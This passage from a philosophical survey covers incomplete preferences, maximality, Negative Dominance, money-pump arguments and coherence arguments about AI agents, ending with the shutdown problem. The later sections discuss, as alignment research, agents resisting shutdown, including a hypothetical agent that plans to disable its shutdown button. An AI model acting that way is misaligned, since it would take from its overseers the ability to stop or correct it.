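Evren's restaurant example applies the argument from mixtures to agents with several utility functions. A coin toss between the two specialist restaurants is better than the mediocre restaurant that serves both kinds of food, whether or not the guest eats meat. The example is persuasive partly because the guest already has a definite taste, so the two utility functions work much like two states of the world, one in which the guest eats meat and one in which the guest does not. But a patient torn between a longer life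 and a less painful one may have no definite preference to discover.

### Negative Dominance

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents a case with no hidden fact. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She is offered four matchsticks for two marbles, and she neither prefers the trade nor prefers to keep what she has. The same is true when she is offered four marbles for two matchsticks. Someone then offers to toss a coin and make the first trade on heads and the second on tails. The question is whether she should prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has.

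On average, the toss gains her one marble and one matchstick. If her utility functions are all the ways of putting positive weights on the two goods, the toss is better on all of them, so she must take it under Heller's rule. Yet she could reasonably refuse either of the trades it might lead to. This violates a principle that Lederman (2023) calls *Negative Dominance* in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, under which one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lederman notes that a consumer takes home only one of a lottery's outcomes.

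The version with priors does not violate the principle in this way. If the farmer tosses a coin between A and B, one possible payoff is 1, which is better than the 0.4 from C. This version conflicts with the principle only if we treat the crops, rather than their payoffs, as the outcomes of the toss, because the farmer ranks neither A nor B above C.

Negative Dominance is appealing, but it conflicts with independence, which Heller's theorem for lotteries assumes. Lederman's argument assumes that Mira cares equally about each extra marble or matchstick and is risk-neutral.

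1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good to her as keeping what she has, and so is the same gamble on marbles. By independence, so is the roll of a four-sided die that gives each of these four results an equal chance.
2. Now improve the die. When she loses four matchsticks she also gains four marbles, and when she loses four marbles she also gains four matchsticks. The improved die is better than keeping what she has.
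3. On two faces of the improved die, she gains four marbles and loses either four matchsticks or none, which is as good to her as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. The other two faces are the same with the goods reversed. By independence, the improved die is as good as the original coin toss between the two trades.

It follows that Mira should prefer the coin toss. Anyone who wants to keep Negative Dominance has to reject one of these steps.

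Lederman replies that the preference would be bizarre. Suppose Mira can keep what she has, make the first trade or make the second. If all three options are acceptable, it is strange that replacing the two trades with a coin toss between them should force her to give up what she has. Heller's rule avoids this oddity because it does not permit her to keep what she has in the three-way choice either. At least one of the trades is an improvement on every weighting of the two goods. Lederman grants this in discussing Levi's rule, but finds the three-way verdict implausible because Mira may keep what she has when only one of the trades is available. Bradley makes the same objection to excluding C, so a reader who accepts that exclusion has already answered much of Lederman's complaint about the coin toss.

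Another defence is that one of the trades may be better for Mira, although it is indeterminate which. The coin toss could then be determinately better than what she has, even though neither trade is determinately better. Lederman considers this a partial explanation. It does not help people who think that some goods are truly incomparable, and they are among those with the strongest reasons to use several utility functions.

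Lederman also shows that an agent can keep Negative Dominance and still have preferences between gambles. In the alternative theory, Mira values a gamble at its average whenever she can rank all its prizes, and she prefers any gamble that gives her better chances of better prizes. She need not prefer the coin toss between the two trades. This theory gives up independence, and Lederman has no explanation of why independence should fail for someone who is neutral about risk. Lederman does not choose between the two theories.

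## Repeated choices, money pumps and the debate over AI agents

Heller's theory covers one decision at a time. It lets the farmer use a prior of 0.4 in one decision and 0.6 in the next, even if no news about the weather arrives in between. This exposes the farmer to a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something worse than it could have kept.

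### A swap and a swap back

Let A+ be the wet-year crop, A, with a subsidy of 0.05 paid in either kind of year. The farmer has a contract to plant A+ and receives two offers before planting.

1. The farmer may swap A+ for the dry-year crop, B. At a prior of 0.4, B is worth 0.6 and A+ is worth 0.45, so the rule permits the swap.
2. The farmer may then swap B for A. At a prior of 0.6, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, so the rule permits this swap too.

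A farmer who accepts both offers ends up with A and has lost 0.05 whatever the weather. The rule does not force this loss, because a farmer using a probability of 0.6 may refuse the first offer and a farmer using 0.4 may refuse the second.

Looking ahead only partly helps. A farmer who is sure to accept the second offer can see that accepting the first means trading A+ for A, which is worse under every prior, so the rule forbids it. But the farmer may not know which prior will seem right later. Suppose the farmer thinks the chance of swapping back is q, whatever the weather. At a prior of 0.3, the first swap is then worth 0.7 − 0.4q and A+ is worth 0.35, so the rule permits the first swap unless q is above 87.5%. A farmer who thinks swapping back is unlikely may therefore make the first swap and still swap back later.

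### Gustafsson's case against incomplete preferences

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump with this structure, the "Single-Souring Money Pump", in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson does not consider it a good way to make money, since the exploiter might only end up exchanging B for A+. But a farmer who accepts both offers has paid for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing all the offers in advance. Gustafsson considers this irrational and asks which of the two choices was the mistake.

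The second swap does not seem to be a mistake, since the loss of A+ is by then a sunk cost and the farmer does not rank B above A. So the first swap must be the mistake. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is a mistake even if the farmer then keeps B. It follows that a rational farmer should not give up a crop for a later choice between a worse version of it and something they do not prefer to that worse version.

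A cautious farmer keeps A+ and avoids this pump, but Gustafsson describes another pump for cautious agents. In terms of the crops, the farmer starts with A and receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series.

1. Pay 0.05 to keep A.
2. Pay 0.10 to keep A.
3. Take B for free.
4. Take B and pay 0.05. Refusing this last offer means keeping A for free.

The cautious farmer reasons backwards. At the fourth offer they might pay for B, since they rank neither outcome above the other. To avoid this, they would take the free B at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between B and paying 0.10 for A, which could go either way. So if they refuse the first offer, they might end up paying 0.10 for A, and otherwise they get B, which they do not prefer to A with a charge of 0.05. This time their caution requires them to accept the first offer and pay 0.05 for a crop they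 already had.

Heller's rule does not require this caution. At a prior of 0.6, a farmer who expects to refuse the fourth offer can also refuse the free B, because A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4. The same farmer can refuse the first two offers and keep A at no cost. Gustafsson's argument therefore counts against the rule only if rationality requires this caution, and that requirement depends on treating A+ as irrelevant once it is no longer available.

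The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz rejects an earlier step, the assumption that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. In an example close to Heller's set-up, Rabinowicz imagines an agent undecided between two complete rankings, one with B at the top and one with B at the bottom. Each swap agrees with one of the rankings, and only the two swaps together are irrational. Gustafsson replies that a standard that rules out only the pair gives the agent no guidance, at the moment of choosing, on what to avoid.

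It could do so if the agent remembered its earlier choices. A farmer who remembers giving up A+ for B can refuse to accept anything worse than A+. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that the argument for complete preferences would fail if rationality required this policy. The objection is that once A+ is gone, an agent with no preference between A and B seems to do nothing wrong by departing from the plan.

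Under Heller's rule, the farmer has a reason to keep B that is unrelated to sunk costs. The farmer's reason for taking B was a prior of at most 0.475, and B is better than A under every such prior. If no news has arrived, the same reason still applies. Gustafsson argues that agents who revise their preferences to escape a pump must have had faulty preferences originally. That is a fair reply to a farmer who settles on one prior for good, but it has less force against a farmer who keeps one only until the offers end.

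### Choosing a whole plan

The farmer can also avoid the loss by applying Heller's rule to *plans*, which specify what to do at every point in a sequence of decisions. The two offers involving A+ allow three plans.

| Plan | Crop planted | Values of p at which the plan is best |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first offer | A+ | 0.475 to 0.7 |
| Accept the first, refuse the second | B | 0.3 to 0.475 |
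| Accept both | A | None |

The rule excludes the third plan because keeping A+ is better by 0.05 under every prior. Holding one prior fixed through both offers also rules it out. Heller's axioms require neither policy, since they concern what the agent would choose from different menus, not the order in which it faces them.

The farmer can carry out a permitted plan without ever breaking the rule later. If a plan is best under some prior, each remaining part of it is also best under that prior among the options still available, because otherwise changing that part would have improved the plan. This holds even if a weather forecast arrives halfway through, provided the farmer had given that forecast a nonzero probability and updates the prior on it in the standard way.

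### One tree and many trees

A *decision tree* sets out an agent's possible choices, and any chance events, in the order they occur. Any plan that Heller's rule permits in a tree has the highest expected utility under some prior in P, so an expected utility maximiser with that prior could choose the same plan. Someone who watched the farmer go through one tree could not tell the farmer from the maximiser.

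Across separate decision trees, the farmer's choices may not all fit a single prior. For example, the farmer may choose A over B in one tree, which requires a probability of at least 0.5 for a wet year, and B over A+ in another, which requires a probability of at most 0.475.

The inconsistency can leave the farmer worse off even without swapping back. Suppose the farmer has two fields in the same year and chooses between A and B for the first and between A+ and B for the second. The payoffs from the two fields are added together.

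| First field | Second field | Total in a wet year | Total in a dry year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| A | B | 1 | 1 |
| B | A+ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| B | B | 0 | 2 |

A farmer who decides about each field separately may choose A for the first and B for the second. The combination in the third row gives 0.05 more than this in either kind of year. If the farmer treats the two fields as one decision, the rule excludes the second row and permits the other three.

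An agent could extend this to its whole life by treating every choice it will ever face as part of one tree and choosing a single plan for that tree. Its behaviour would then be consistent with a single prior, so it would not reveal the agent's incompleteness. The incompleteness would affect only what else the agent might have done. Two farmers with the same set of priors could choose different life plans, and a small subsidy for one plan would not necessarily make the other unacceptable.

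Even in a single decision tree, maximality can permit a choice that no expected utility maximiser would make. If the plans lead to crops A, B and C, for example, it permits C. But it rules out C if the farmer can also plan to toss a coin between A and B.

### Coherence arguments about AI agents

Some researchers who worry about powerful AI argue that a capable agent will act like an expected utility maximiser, because any other agent would throw away resources in some situation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem establishes this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes complete preferences and is not about losses. Money-pump arguments are about losses, but they also need assumptions about how agents handle a series of trades.

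John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) give a different argument for complete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?* They imagine choosing a pizza together, where each can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both, while David ranks it above both. John therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. These vetoes can stop them from making the two swaps in turn, which would get them from mushroom to the pepperoni they both prefer.

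John and David can solve this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Under the contract, John gives up the first veto with some probability, and David gives up the second with some other probability. They set the two probabilities so that they are as likely as before to end up with anchovy, but more likely to get pepperoni and less likely to get mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences of this kind has a reason to complete them.

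The veto works like Bewley's inertia, under which the agent keeps what it has unless every prior favours a change. A farmer who holds A and follows inertia refuses to swap it for B, so he never gets the later offer to swap B for A+. Heller's rule permits both swaps. If the farmer applies the rule to plans, it excludes keeping A, because the plan that leads to A+ is better under every prior. The farmer gets the benefit of the contract without completing any preferences.

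Thornley makes a similar point in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, using what Thornley calls the *Caprice Rule*. An agent following this rule rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Such an agent never settles for something worse than an option it has already turned down, so a farmer who gave up A+ for B would refuse A.

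Thornley also argues that money pumps put little pressure on an agent to change, because an agent that can foresee the trades can follow the Caprice Rule, and one that cannot will not notice that it has missed anything. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might still give a short-sighted agent complete preferences.

Wentworth objects that an agent may look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley answers by adding chance events to the tree. If the farmer thinks there is an even chance of being offered A+ after switching to B, the switch becomes a lottery whose odds depend on what the farmer would do if the offer came. This works for uncertainty about known possibilities but does not cover offers the agent has never thought of.

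The Caprice Rule resembles maximality applied to plans, so it too can permit a plan that no utility maximiser would choose, unless the agent can randomise between plans. Thornley says that an agent following the rule cannot be represented as maximising utility. That is true of the agent's choices across different trees, but in one tree that includes random plans, an agent maximising a single utility function could choose the same plan.

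Another commenter asked whether the Caprice Rule simply completes the agent's preferences over time. Thornley agreed that this could happen once the agent had faced a wide enough range of options, but said it might take a very long time or never happen.

Petersen (2023) addresses this worry in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for agents with incomplete preferences that Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who criticises Heller's kind of rule) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Strong Maximality discards every option that ranks below another, then discards any option that the agent judges equal to a discarded one. Petersen's version for sequences permits a plan only if it passes this test among the plans still available and did not rank below any of them earlier. Petersen proves that an agent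 with stable preferences that uses this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

Petersen denies that the rule makes preferences complete when the agent can foresee its possible choices. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards either. Once it is walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but that does not show that the mule preferred hay at the start. For agents that meet unforeseen choices, Petersen proves that no completion occurs unless new options appear. Even then, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much completion can occur.

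Petersen is right about which plans are open to the agent at the start, but Wentworth and Lorell's concern is about how the agent behaves afterwards. An agent that applies Heller's rule to its whole life may choose among many plans, but will then act as if it had only one prior. If people's safety depends on what the agent does after choosing, it may not help them that the agent could have chosen a different plan.

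### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the *shutdown problem*, which is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to influence whether they press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the theorem behind it. Under certain assumptions, including that the agent does not care about interference with the button for its own sake, an agent that prefers what will happen if it stays on will try to prevent the button press, and one that prefers what will happen if it shuts down will try to cause it.

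Thornley's proposal is to give the agent preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer collecting three coins in an hour to collecting two in an hour, but would have no preference between a history that lasts an hour and one that lasts a day. Thorstad reports an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in 2026 to train agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths:

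$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\log_2\Pr(L=l)$$

Here L is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Cullen and colleagues also measured usefulness, the share of available coins the agent collected given the length it had chosen. Their trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

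Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a loss in performance. In one example, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which adds three more. A standard agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time and collects fewer on average. Adding coins that can be reached only in the longer game can make this loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the loss. They also intend the agent to be indifferent to such gains, since an agent that keeps itself running whenever it gains by doing so has a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad doubts that this benefit justifies the loss, because the existing arguments do not show that agents would resist shutdown when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe.

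Heller's rule alone would not keep an agent willing to shut down. Suppose some of the agent's utility functions favour long histories and others favour short ones. The agent can accept shutdown with two coins, or spend one coin on disabling the button and finish much later with four. Heller's rule permits both options, because each is best on some utility function. An agent that plans its whole life in advance could consistently decide to disable the button and then do so. A lack of preference between short and long histories is therefore not enough, and Thornley's proposal adds conditions on how the agent chooses when its actions affect the probabilities of different lengths.

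Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose a different solution to the shutdown problem in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain on the task can justify disobeying it. The incomplete preferences in their theory are the human's. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues show that a person who has to choose between incomparable options may make the opposite choice another time and so appear irrational to the AI.

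They suggest that such a person might combine two utility functions using an implicit weight. If the weight varies from one comparison to the next, the person's choices fit Heller's rule for sets of utility functions. Each comparison is then a separate tree, and the person may choose A over B in one and B over A+ in another. Under a model with a single utility function, at least one of those choices must be a mistake, even though the person had a reason for each.
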